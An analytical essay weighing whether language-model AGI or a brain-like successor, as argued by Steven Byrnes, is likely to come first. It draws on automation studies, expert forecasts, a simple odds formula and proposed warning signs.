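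Each company measured its own staff using its own models and records (including Slack messages at Anthropic), and outsiders can't check the results. The figures also measure how much work AI does, but one rare idea could matter more than all the rest. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmarks may not reflect real-world automation either, and propose other measures, such as capital's share of research spending.

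The most useful independent evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra credit for graphics chips and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

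The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors who reviewed the two papers rejected both, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach, but Kirgis and colleagues call the results unambiguously poor and have released material so that others can judge. When they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

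The agents were worse at following through on ideas than at proposing them. They proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and gave them up. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They consulted automated reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and pointed out many of the faults the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

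Two papers are a very small sample, and several stronger models have come out since. The questions were also much easier than finding a new basis for AI, because other people had already answered them within a few months using existing methods.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI could find a new method sooner if each improvement in language models made the next one easier. Suppose a 10% improvement helps researchers find a further 5%, which helps them find another 2.5%. If the gains keep halving, the total approaches 20%. If each improvement instead led to another at least as large, the total would keep growing.

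*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, models this kind of feedback. In a note METR (2026) published about the paper in July, two of them ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". An acceleration might stall for lack of data, computation or experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their numerical estimates very loose and a first draft. They are least sure how much progress in algorithms would speed up as models improve, and this is the link that matters most for finding a new method.

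Even self-sustaining feedback might not lead to a brain-like system, because agents could spend years making language models cheaper and better at programming without considering a different method.

### Why a missing idea may be harder to automate

Automatic search needs a score that rises as the search gets closer to the answer. DiscoRL used its agents' performance as the score, and AlphaEvolve used an evaluator supplied by the user. Byrnes, however, expects a brain-like algorithm to do almost nothing useful until all its essential parts are in place.

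Suppose the algorithm has five parts, and each could take ten forms. If each correct part improved the system a little by itself, a program could find the right forms one part at a time, in at most 50 trials. If nothing worked until all five parts were right, it might need 100,000 trials. Byrnes's guess about computation implies a cost of $13,000 per trial, so the search could cost up to $650,000 in the first case and $1.3 billion in the second.

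The four biggest spenders on data centres invest more than $1.3 billion a day, so on Byrnes's assumptions they could afford even the hard version. If he is right about the cost, automated search is a more serious possibility than he allows. But somebody must first do most of the conceptual work, which is to know which five parts to vary and write a list of forms that includes the right ones.

Research agents need to judge whether an idea that has failed so far deserves more time, even if they don't need a score at every step. Kirgis and colleagues found their agents especially bad at this. An agent that gives up a good hypothesis after a poor test would probably also give up an incomplete version of the cortex's algorithm, since by Byrnes's account it would look like a failure. The agents might also favour familiar methods, because nearly everything in their training data about successful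 AI concerns gradient descent and deep networks.

Some evidence suggests that models' judgement is improving. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's June report, the best model's choice of the next step in research sessions beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. These are Anthropic's own figures, and choosing the next step in a project is much easier than choosing the project. The new mathematics of 2026 also suggests that models' judgement is improving, though people chose the problems.

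Some past breakthroughs also look within reach of research agents. The transformer was largely a rearrangement of known parts, and its inventors could see from the translation score that it worked. A good research agent in 2017 might have tried the same thing. If the next method is a similar rearrangement, agents have a fair chance of finding it. Byrnes thinks the missing idea is further from known methods than that, and the evidence so far gives no reason to expect current agents to find such an idea on their own.

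### Byrnes's two answers

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says he doesn't believe language models will discover a more brain-like successor. He thinks they will probably help, but he doesn't expect them to be fundamentally different from other tools that have helped researchers, such as PyTorch (software for building neural networks), arXiv (a site where researchers post papers) and Google.

This forecast depends on his view that language models can't develop really new concepts. The comparison already looks a little strained, because a search engine can't take a research question and do all the engineering for a paper. Language models could bring the discovery forward even without developing new concepts. Agents are already good at building and running the kind of toy model on which Byrnes thinks progress depends, so a researcher with a promising theory of the cortex could use them to test many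 more versions of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of an Anthropic report, similarly warns that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Byrnes's estimate of 5 to 25 years for the next paradigm may therefore be too long even if he is right about what language models can't do.

His other reply is that he isn't sure he cares. Even if language models find the new method almost by themselves, he thinks the world before the change is a lesser problem, and most AI safety researchers are already working on it. He wants to discuss what happens afterwards, when a far more capable kind of AI exists.

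That focus is reasonable for someone worried about the danger, but it leaves open which kind of AGI will come first, and how people find the method could affect what follows. If an independent researcher finds and publishes it, Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to use it. If a company's own agents find it, the company could keep it secret, at least for a while, and have the same agents work on making the new system safe. How much they could do would depend on the time available, which Byrnes expects to be short.

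## Who expects which route first, and how to turn the arguments into odds

Prominent people in AI often say publicly when they expect AGI, but less often how they think it will be built. Their remarks about what today's systems lack are easy to misread. Someone who says that something is missing may mean only that the field needs new ideas, which developers could add to a language model. Saying that language models have to be replaced is a stronger claim, and saying that the replacement will be based on the brain is stronger still.

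### What leading researchers say is missing

Ilya Sutskever helped build the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he said that current methods would go some distance and then "peter out". He doubted that scaling up a hundredfold would transform what models can do.

His reason is that models generalise much worse than people. He imagines one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career. Companies train models like the first student, but even more intensively, and he thinks this helps explain why models do so well on tests but make silly mistakes in ordinary work.

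Sutskever accepts that evolution prepared people to learn vision and movement, but he argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for this, and people still learn them reliably from few examples. He concludes that people simply have a better learning method. Byrnes makes a similar argument about farming and rockets. Sutskever also cautions that real neurons may do more computation than researchers think, a point Byrnes would resist.

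He says he has many opinions about what the better method is but can't discuss them freely. He looks for ideas with "correct inspiration from the brain", such as the artificial neuron and the principle that a network should learn from experience. These ideas are far more general than an account of what each layer of the cortex does. He also doesn't say that language models must be abandoned, and his list of what might follow today's pretraining included a different kind of pretraining and more reinforcement learning. The Decoder (2025) reported his later clarification that scaling would keep delivering improvements and wouldn't stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. Byrnes reached almost the same position seven months later, when he stopped using the word "plateau".

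Sutskever wants to build a system like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it. That sounds brain-like, but if his company first pretrained it on text, it would be a hybrid that is hard to classify.

Other well-known figures are further from Byrnes's view. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and has a doctorate in neuroscience, told an Axios conference in December 2025 that scaling would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it, though he suspected one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI, which he heads, was confident it knew how to build AGI. When he launched GPT-5 that August, he said it still lacked something important because it didn't learn continuously as people used it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and he has suggested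 that longer contexts might substitute for continual learning. Yann LeCun, by contrast, wants to replace language models with systems that learn to predict the physical world.

Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI and Tesla, is often described as having changed his view, and his is the best-known case. In October 2025 he called AI agents "slop" and said they would take another decade to work properly. Two months later, as Wiblin recounts, he tried newer coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. His second statement was about how useful agents had become for programming, so he could hold it and still think AGI was ten years away. Neither statement was about replacing language models.

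| Person | Are new ideas needed? | Must language models be replaced? | Is the answer in the brain? | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Some, such as continual learning | No | No | Heads OpenAI |
| Amodei | Perhaps none | No | No | Heads Anthropic |
| Hassabis | Probably one or two | No | Not mainly | Heads Google DeepMind, which sells language models and studies other methods |
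| Karpathy | Yes, in October 2025 | No | No | Ran an education start-up at the time |
| Sutskever | Yes | He leaves it open | For inspiration | His start-up has raised $3 billion to try a different method |
| LeCun | Yes | Yes | Loosely | His start-up develops world models |
| Byrnes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Studies the safety of brain-like AGI |

These views match their holders' interests fairly closely. Altman and Amodei have to persuade investors to pay for data centres, which is much easier if the present method leads to AGI. Sutskever has to persuade investors that a company with far fewer chips can win. He told Patel that his rivals spend much of their money on serving customers, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017. He may be right, but his investors' returns depend on it. Byrnes has no product to sell, though his research matters most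 if he is right about the route.

People's beliefs could also shape their interests. LeCun criticised language models for years while working for Meta, which was building them, and he started his company afterwards. Statements that go against the speaker's interest, such as Altman's admission about GPT-5 and Hassabis's remark about breakthroughs, probably deserve the most weight. Both men said that new ideas were needed, but neither said that language models had to be replaced.

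### The people in the field

Byrnes thinks very few people who work on AI safety share his view. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that more than 95% of those working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He says many of them agree, when asked directly, that AI methods might change a great deal before then, but answer every other question as if they won't. As evidence for his guess, he reports scrolling through 20 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, before finding one that didn't assume language models would reach superintelligence.

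Academic AI researchers seem to lean the other way. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed the field for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research (AAAI 2025), and 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

This is weaker evidence that experts reject the language-model route than people often claim. The survey had 475 respondents, about 67% from universities and 19% from companies. About a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 36% answered those in another chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the same share answered the AGI questions, the 76% would be about 130 people. Researchers with strong opinions about AGI may have been the most likely to answer.

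The survey asked about the need for new ideas, though many people have read the answers as predictions that something else will replace language models. "Current AI approaches" covers everything the field does now, including reinforcement learning and perhaps LeCun's video models, so a respondent could choose "very unlikely" without thinking language models any worse than the alternatives. Someone like Hassabis, who expects AGI to come from a scaled-up language model plus one or two breakthroughs, might well say that scaling alone is unlikely to succeed while still expecting the language-model route to win.

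According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report found that current systems struggle with long-term planning, can't learn continuously and lack the structured memory of past events that people have. It also found gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the real world. People who favour brain-like AGI would recognise these weaknesses, but so would Altman, whose company is trying to add continual learning to its own models.

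The survey is also old for this field. Its panel of 24 researchers worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before coding agents became good enough to change Karpathy's mind, so the same people might answer differently now.

The two groups probably differ partly because of who joins them. People who expected language models to become dangerous soon had a reason to go into AI safety, while university researchers have a reason to hope that progress doesn't depend on a billion dollars' worth of chips. Both figures partly reflect who works in each field, so neither 95% nor 76% is a good estimate of the probability.

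### Dates without methods

Most AGI forecasts give a date without specifying how AGI will be built. Byrnes's is one of the few for a particular route. In June 2025 he estimated that the next paradigm was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or between 2030 and 2050, but added that nobody really knows.

He doesn't rule out the early end because language models developed quickly, or the late end because some simple ideas took decades to find. He also points out that deep learning was a backwater only 13 years before he wrote. He says he spends little time on the question because he thinks people should prepare for both five-year and 25-year timelines.

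Sutskever gave Patel a similar range, saying that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. In his essay *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis argues that no known method is enough for AGI and guesses that the missing insights will take 5 to 15 years. He thinks the result may be a slight change to the design of language models or a neurosymbolic system, which would combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. He is about as pessimistic as Byrnes about present language models but does not expect a brain-like successor.

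Early in 2025, Ruthenis wrote that if language models solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. They haven't solved it, but their results in 2026 were much better than he expected. He had also written that software agents broke down once a program became complicated. His doubts now look less well founded. Byrnes's doubts are harder to test, for the same reasons that his comparison with chess engines is so convenient.

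People who expect language models to reach AGI give earlier dates. In March 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who works on AI governance for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. In January Wiblin would have been pretty shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027, but by July he could imagine it. He now finds it plausible for 2028, and says evidence from 2026 moved his forecast about a year earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put his median at about 2028 when the group published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. By that November he was saying around 2030, and the group has revised its estimates since then.

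The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), got much later dates. Its June 2026 publication *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median 80% chance that most of its panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100. If AGI arrives by then, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

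None of these forecasts settles which route will come first. A forecast of 2028 nearly implies language models, because no rival could plausibly be ready by then. But a forecast of 2050 could come from someone who expects language models to fail and a new method to replace them, or from someone who expects language models to succeed slowly. Wiblin's reasons for keeping long timelines open include both possibilities. One is that current models may lack a crucial ability that present training can't easily supply, such as learning from few examples in unfamiliar territory, which would help a rival. Another is that AI could take over the research but only double the speed of progress, because experiments still need chips, which would delay AGI from language models without favoring a rival.

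A useful forecasting question would ask what kind of system the first AGI will be and say in advance how to classify a hybrid. Byrnes partly answers this question by estimating that brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, and he has said clearly that he doesn't expect the language-model route to reach AGI at all.

### A simple calculation

We can roughly combine these views. Let *p* be the chance that language models can ever reach AGI. Let *L* be the median number of years until they do, assuming they can. Let *B* be the median number of years until somebody builds brain-like AGI, ignoring whether language models get there first.

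Assume also that each route has constant yearly odds, so that a route which hasn't succeeded by next year will have the same chance in the following year as it has now. A median of 5 years then means about a 13% chance every year, and a median of 15 years means about 4.5%. Over any short period, the chance of success is proportional to 1/*L* for one route and 1/*B* for the other. If both routes work, the probability that brain-like AGI comes first is therefore

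(1/*B*) / (1/*L* + 1/*B*) = *L*/(*L* + *B*)

With *L* = 5 and *B* = 15 this is 5/20, or 25%. If language models can't reach AGI, brain-like AGI comes first by default, so long as no other method exists. Putting the two cases together, the chance that brain-like AGI comes first is

(1 − *p*) + *p* × *L*/(*L* + *B*)

If *p* is 0.5, this is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 62.5%. If *p* is 0.9, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25, or 32.5%. The table gives other cases, all with *B* at 15 years, the middle of Byrnes's range.

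| Chance that language models can reach AGI (*p*) | *L* = 2 years | *L* = 5 years | *L* = 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 62.5% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 21% | 32.5% | 46% |
| 1 | 12% | 25% | 40% |

The result depends much more on *p* than on *L*. If *L* is 5, the two routes are equally likely to come first when *p*, the probability that language models are capable of AGI, is two thirds. If *p* is lower, the brain-like route is more likely to come first, even though it is three times slower. If *p* is 0.9, the odds favor language models by about two to one.

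Placing people on the scale is partly guesswork. Byrnes says that language models won't get to AGI, "not soon, not ever", though he admits he could be wrong. A *p* of 0.05 would give him about 96%. Ruthenis gave a 20% chance that someone could rig up a system from language models that takes off, which would make *p* about 0.2. The AAAI survey's 76% can't be converted to *p* because it is a share of people, not a probability. Using the survey would also make *p* too low, since *p* should include language models with a good deal of new engineering and the survey asked about scaling current approaches.

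The calculation also shows why the date someone expects AGI is a poor guide to which route they expect first. With *L* = 5 and *B* = 15, the median time until the first AGI of either kind is about four years if *p* is 0.9 and seven years if *p* is 0.5. So two people whose median dates are three years apart, a small gap in this field, could expect different routes to come first. When both routes work, only the ratio of *L* to *B* affects the odds. Expecting language-model AGI in 2 years and brain-like AGI in 6 gives brain-like AGI a 25% chance of coming first, and so does expecting them in 20 and 60.

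### What the formula leaves out

Constant yearly odds describe Byrnes's forecast badly. With a median of 15 years, they give brain-like AGI a 21% chance of arriving within five years, which he doubts, and a 31% chance of taking more than 25. That leaves less than half of the probability inside the range he calls probable. Suppose instead that brain-like AGI can't arrive in the first five years and has a median of ten more years after that. If language models can reach AGI at all, they have an even chance of doing so in those five years, and the brain-like route comes first in a third of the remaining cases. Its chance of coming first when both routes work falls from 25% to about 17%. With *p* at 0.9, its total chance of coming first falls from 32.5% to 25%.

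A third method would take probability from both sides, but mostly from the brain-like route. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in a long reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, doesn't think brain-like AGI is more likely than not even if the first AGI is very different from a language model. Ruthenis's neurosymbolic system would be one example of a third method. If a third method also has a median of 15 years and *p* is 0.5, language models come first 30% of the time, and the other two 35% each. The brain-like figure falls from 62.5% to 35%, while language models lose only 7.5 points. Most of the brain-like route's chances in the simple formula came from the assumption that it would come first if language models failed. Byrnes's strongest evidence is that the brain exists, but this doesn't show that people will find the brain's method before another one.

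Under the same assumption, the formula gives the brain-like route a finite median, so one of the routes is certain to succeed eventually. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, by contrast, gave a 20% chance that there will be no agreed AGI by 2100. This doesn't change which route is more likely to come first, but it does mean that some of the 62.5% covers cases in which neither route succeeds for a very long time.

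The routes also affect each other, which the formula ignores. If language-model agents help researchers find a brain-like method, *B* might fall from 15 to 10, which raises the brain-like chance to 40% when *p* is 0.9 and 67% when *p* is 0.5. If language models instead take people and chips that brain-like research needs, and *B* rises to 25, the chances are 25% and 58% for the same values of *p*. The effect is smaller for someone with a low *p* because they already expect language models to fail. But agents that can speed up the search for a brain-like method may well speed up work on language models at least as much. With *L* at 3 and *B* at 10, the brain-like chance is 31% when *p* is 0.9, close to where it started.

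Hybrids make the largest difference. Greenblatt expects people to combine any new method with imitation learning, and Hassabis's remark that language models will be at least a key component of AGI also suggests a hybrid. The formula has to count each hybrid as a win for one route or the other. With *p* at 0.9 and the original medians, language models come first 67.5% of the time. If a third of those wins were hybrids, and someone who cared about lasting changes to the weights counted them all as brain-like, the brain-like route would go from 32.5% to 55% and become the favourite, even if nobody's factual beliefs had changed.

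## Observations that would show the order changing

The odds in the previous section depended mostly on *p*, the chance that language models can reach AGI at all. A useful sign is one that people could observe well before AGI and that should change their estimate of *p*, or of how soon either route will succeed. It can do that only if the two sides disagree about how likely it is.

Suppose someone starts with *p* at 0.5 and then learns that a model has passed some test. They had thought a pass by that date 60% likely if language models can reach AGI and 20% likely if they can't. Their new value of *p* should be

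(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

With medians of 5 and 15 years for the two routes, a pass lowers the chance that brain-like AGI comes first from 62.5% to about 44%, so language-model-based AGI becomes more likely to come first. If the date had gone by without a pass, *p* would have fallen to a third and the chance that brain-like AGI comes first would have risen to 75%.

Another benchmark record should barely change *p*. If a record is 99% likely on one view and 95% likely on the other, it should move *p* only from 0.5 to 0.51. Rising revenue and investment in alternatives are just as uninformative. Business Standard's *AI founders who walked away from Bezos' Prometheus to model the universe* reports that Prometheus, a start-up co-founded by Jeff Bezos, raised $12 billion in June 2026. That is less than the four biggest spenders on data centres invest in a week, and in a boom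 investors would probably fund such companies whichever side was right. A slowdown in language models could also fit both views if a shortage of chips caused it.

### Seven signs

The "Byrnes" column below gives the predictions of someone who thinks that language models can't reach AGI and that a brain-like method will.

| Sign | If language models are on course for AGI | If Byrnes is right | Position in late 2026 |
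|---|---|---|---|
| A model masters a field removed from its training data | Yes, given enough scale and several rounds of study | No, whatever textbooks it gets | Models trained only on old text have written one-line programs and produced fragments of later physics |
| A language model runs a year-long project with nobody correcting it | Yes, probably within a few years | Never | An AI manager lost most of a café's money in two months |
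| A model's weights take in thousands of lessons, with later ones building on earlier ones | Yes, unless good notes make it unnecessary | Not where the lessons need really new concepts | Experiments have covered two or three skills in a row |
| A system trained without human text does useful intellectual work | Not before language models can do the same work | Yes, but very late | The best-known systems play games |
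| A learner that isn't a transformer beats language models at equal computation | Perhaps, but developers would absorb it | Yes, eventually by a huge margin | State-space models have roughly matched transformers |
| Laboratories move large training budgets to another method | Only to a hybrid | Perhaps not, because the new method needs so little computation | xAI moved a large share to reinforcement learning, but still on a language model |
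| A simulation of cortex performs a real task | Not in time to matter | Yes, once somebody has the right theory | The simulations described earlier imitate brain activity, and Byrnes called such work toy models in 2025 |

The budget row is a less useful sign for Byrnes's approach than for LeCun's. A large shift of money would be strong evidence for LeCun's kind of world model, which needs a lot of video and computation. Byrnes expects a method that can run on a few chips, so on his view budgets might not shift until it was too late to be a useful warning.

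The comparison at equal computation is the sign most likely to reveal a change early, because researchers can make it with small systems. It requires training systems of both kinds on the same task with the same number of operations, then repeating this at several sizes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a transformer solves 40% of a set of problems after 10²⁰ FLOP and 50% after 10²¹, while a rival solves 10% and then 30%. The gap shrinks by 10 points with each tenfold increase in computation, so the rival would catch up at 10²³ FLOP if both trends held.

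Comparing a new kind of model with language models requires a task that both perform. Business Standard describes a new model from the start-up Accelerated Understanding that doesn't use a transformer and has handled 5 trillion pieces of data in one prompt, about 5 million times what leading language models can typically take. The model predicts physical processes. Its capacity for data may be very useful for designing chips, but it doesn't show whether the method would be better at reasoning or writing.

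### Models trained only on old text

The removed-field test is the closest to Byrnes's argument about linear algebra. It is hard to run as he describes it because linear algebra appears throughout physics, economics and computer code. Several groups have removed knowledge more easily by training a model only on text written before a certain date.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They tested this model and smaller versions of it on Python programming, which nobody could have written about in 1930. Each model was given a few example programs in its context and 100 tries at each problem. The models improved slowly with scale, but solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on the modern web. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes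 to an example. In one case, the model was given a function that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, and changed a plus sign to a minus to write the function that moves it back.

That is a long way from mastering a field. But this model's failure is only weak evidence that a much better one would fail. It read at most a few percent as much text as leading models, which train on tens of trillions of tokens, and much of that text was badly scanned. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary scans of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on hand-typed copies. They planned to train a model at the level of GPT-3 by the summer of 2026, and estimated that enough old text exists to train one like the original ChatGPT. If such a model passed, it would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view, while another failure would be only modest evidence for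 it.

Demis Hassabis proposed a harder version in February 2026. He suggested training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports a similar attempt by Michael Hla, an independent researcher. He trained a model on text from before 1900 and prompted it with observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a man in a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. The model once wrote that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly failed and produced phrases that sounded like old physics books.

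Hla's prompts also made the task easier than Einstein's, because someone who already knew the answer chose the clues. A fair test would require the model to work out that the lift mattered.

Later knowledge can also get in by accident. Levine and colleagues' model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably from wrongly dated documents or modern footnotes to old ones. They also used current Claude models to help turn it into a chatbot. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks that uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The check measures how unlikely each event is according to a model, and whether the model can give the event's date. A model that can't date events after its cut-off may be bad at dating events in general, so the check also tests it on earlier ones.

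The opposite error is also possible. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports on a model of classical Chinese with a cut-off of 1840. Its knowledge fades gradually, starting before that year, because officials compiled the court chronicles of each reign only after it ended. A model limited to text from before 1911 would likewise know less about the physics of 1911 than a physicist of the time, who could talk to colleagues and see unpublished results.

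Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doesn't expect better data to solve the problem. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he accepts that a language model could probably derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions if given them. He argues that it could not come up with the assumptions itself, because there were too few observations to generalise from and no earlier premises to deduce them from. He proposes a world model that obeys physics, which puts him closer to LeCun than to Byrnes.

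An experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues suggests that a model can predict well without finding the simple idea behind the data. As Zhang recounts it, they gave an AI model data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something from the data, but it came up with a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. But Mullainathan thinks that the AI disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture introduced some small new abstractions, which is more than a search through known ideas would produce.

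### Removing results but leaving the concepts

Other researchers test models on discoveries that scientists made after the models' training data ended. This test is easier, because the training data already covers all the concepts involved.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) links success on such tests to facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The idea comes from an old statistical rule. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, a well-calibrated model trained on many one-off facts should assign more probability to statements it has never seen, some of them true and others invented.

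Call the share of one-off facts μ. Leaving out terms for calibration and sampling error, the expected chance that the model produces a true new statement lies between

α(1 − ρ)μ and βμ

where α and β are the lowest and highest chances that a plausible unseen statement is true, and ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that aren't even plausible. If μ is 20%, α is 10%, and β and ρ are both 50%, the result is between 1% and 10%. The model also pays for its discoveries in errors. Where only one plausible statement in ten is true, it makes nine false ones for every discovery.

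The group trained two families of open models on data with different shares of one-off facts. Some models had to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and others had to propose DNA changes that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. A proposal counted only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's cut-off. Training on a larger share of one-off facts consistently led to more discoveries.

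This is further evidence that models can go beyond what they have read. But the theory is about determining which of a fixed set of possible statements are true. It doesn't cover inventions like the matrix, which made it possible to state things that nobody could have stated before. Byrnes already accepts that models can combine known concepts in new ways, so a success of this kind shouldn't change *p* much.

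Failures on this easier kind of test are harder to reconcile with language-model-based AGI coming first. *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents on steps from 30 research papers and compared their performance on papers from before and after each model's training cut-off. It concludes that the agents falter on truly novel problems. However, some of the cut-off dates were estimates, and the results came out in June, before the strongest models of 2026 were released.

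### Learning a language from nothing

Byrnes suggests another removal test in *Foom & Doom 1*, which is to leave all grammatical language out of a language model's training data and prompt. He predicts that the model would never start producing any. Children who grow up without hearing or seeing a grammatical language create one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

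*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) comes close to this set-up. The researchers trained a transformer on no natural-language text, only on invented "languages" that each followed their own randomly chosen rules of cause and effect. When they then put real text in the model's context, it learned to predict how the text continued, even though its weights were frozen. That is more than one might expect from Byrnes's account of in-context learning. But people had written the text in its context, and predicting the next token is much easier than inventing a language or doing useful work, so the experiment doesn't satisfy the fourth sign in the table.

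### How much warning there would be

Byrnes expects most of the signs in his column to arrive too late to help, because he thinks a new method could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligence within two years, after at most 30 person-years of work. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that assumes language models lead to superintelligence, people and AIs do millions of person-years of work to make the same progress. Byrnes doesn't rule out a single training run going from an apparent toy to superintelligence, perhaps within a week.

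His threshold for "relevant" is fairly low. A method would count if it helped with AI or weapons research, opened up a huge market, or was just visibly intelligent. A brain-like method might earn money in robotics before it met any of these conditions. Its makers would have little reason to release early versions, since they wouldn't need revenue to buy chips, and their engineers could achieve more by improving the system than by turning it into a product.

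Greenblatt disputes nearly every step. He expects weaker versions to come first and to run on huge clusters alongside language models. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will have used a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. That would be hard to miss, at least inside the company that did it.

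Byrnes argues that a gradual rise needs a bottleneck that keeps an impressive system from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. Greenblatt suggests efficiency. He expects early versions to be about a thousand times less efficient than the brain, and he thinks closing that gap would take a while.

His evidence comes from Go, where he estimates that AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations of skill for each tenfold increase in computation. A skilled player might be 2 standard deviations above the median player, and a program far beyond any human about 7.5. He estimates that getting from one to the other takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. One of his sources is a training run in which AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from about the level of the 1,000th best human to somewhat better than the best between hours 15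 and 40. He warns that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and that the final program used a larger network and trained for much longer.

Whether a 30- to 300-fold increase in computation gives any warning depends on the starting cost. If a run that reaches skilled human level costs $13,000, as Byrnes's guess implies, the climb from there costs at most $4 million, and a small group could pay for it quietly. If that run costs $200 million, as Greenblatt's figure of 1,000-fold inefficiency implies, the climb costs $6 billion to $60 billion, unless better algorithms lower the cost on the way. Greenblatt expects slower gains than in Go, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computation around the level of top humans. At that rate, the climb would take nearly 40,000 times the computation and would cost about $500 million even from Byrnes's starting price.

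Go is probably a more favorable case than other kinds of work. Byrnes instead uses Go as an analogy, comparing language models to the programs that came before AlphaGo, which were quite good, and the next paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this implies language models will automate a large share of human work before a new method overtakes them with vast computation, which is very different from a breakthrough by a small group with few resources. Byrnes had called the analogy imperfect, but Greenblatt's argument is stronger on this point.

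Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about whether mixing in imitation would help. Byrnes imagines giving a woman a module that makes her repeat what she hears people say in similar situations. He thinks it would hinder her, because a person who doesn't understand something should ask about it instead of repeating it. Greenblatt replied that human data only has to help somehow, and that language models already get better at many unrelated tasks by reading random computer code. If Greenblatt is right, a half-finished brain-like method would produce an unusually good language model, which the equal-computation test could detect.

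Another reader argued that natural selection keeps only changes that help, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it evolved, and engineers should expect partial versions to be useful too. Someone else answered that steam engines also developed gradually, yet a person copying a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that works until the last piece is in. Byrnes's argument can allow for useful partial versions as long as they do nothing language models can't already do, which is plausible because language models can do so much.

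The two sides are closer on timing than their language suggests. One reply under the post puts the takeoff at six months to a few years, depending on what one counts, with some chance of about a decade. Byrnes's range is zero to two years. They differ more on where the signs would appear, which is in big companies' training runs and products on Greenblatt's view and in obscure papers about toy models on Byrnes's. If Byrnes is right, a thorough search that found none of his signs would show at most that brain-like AGI was unlikely within the next two years.
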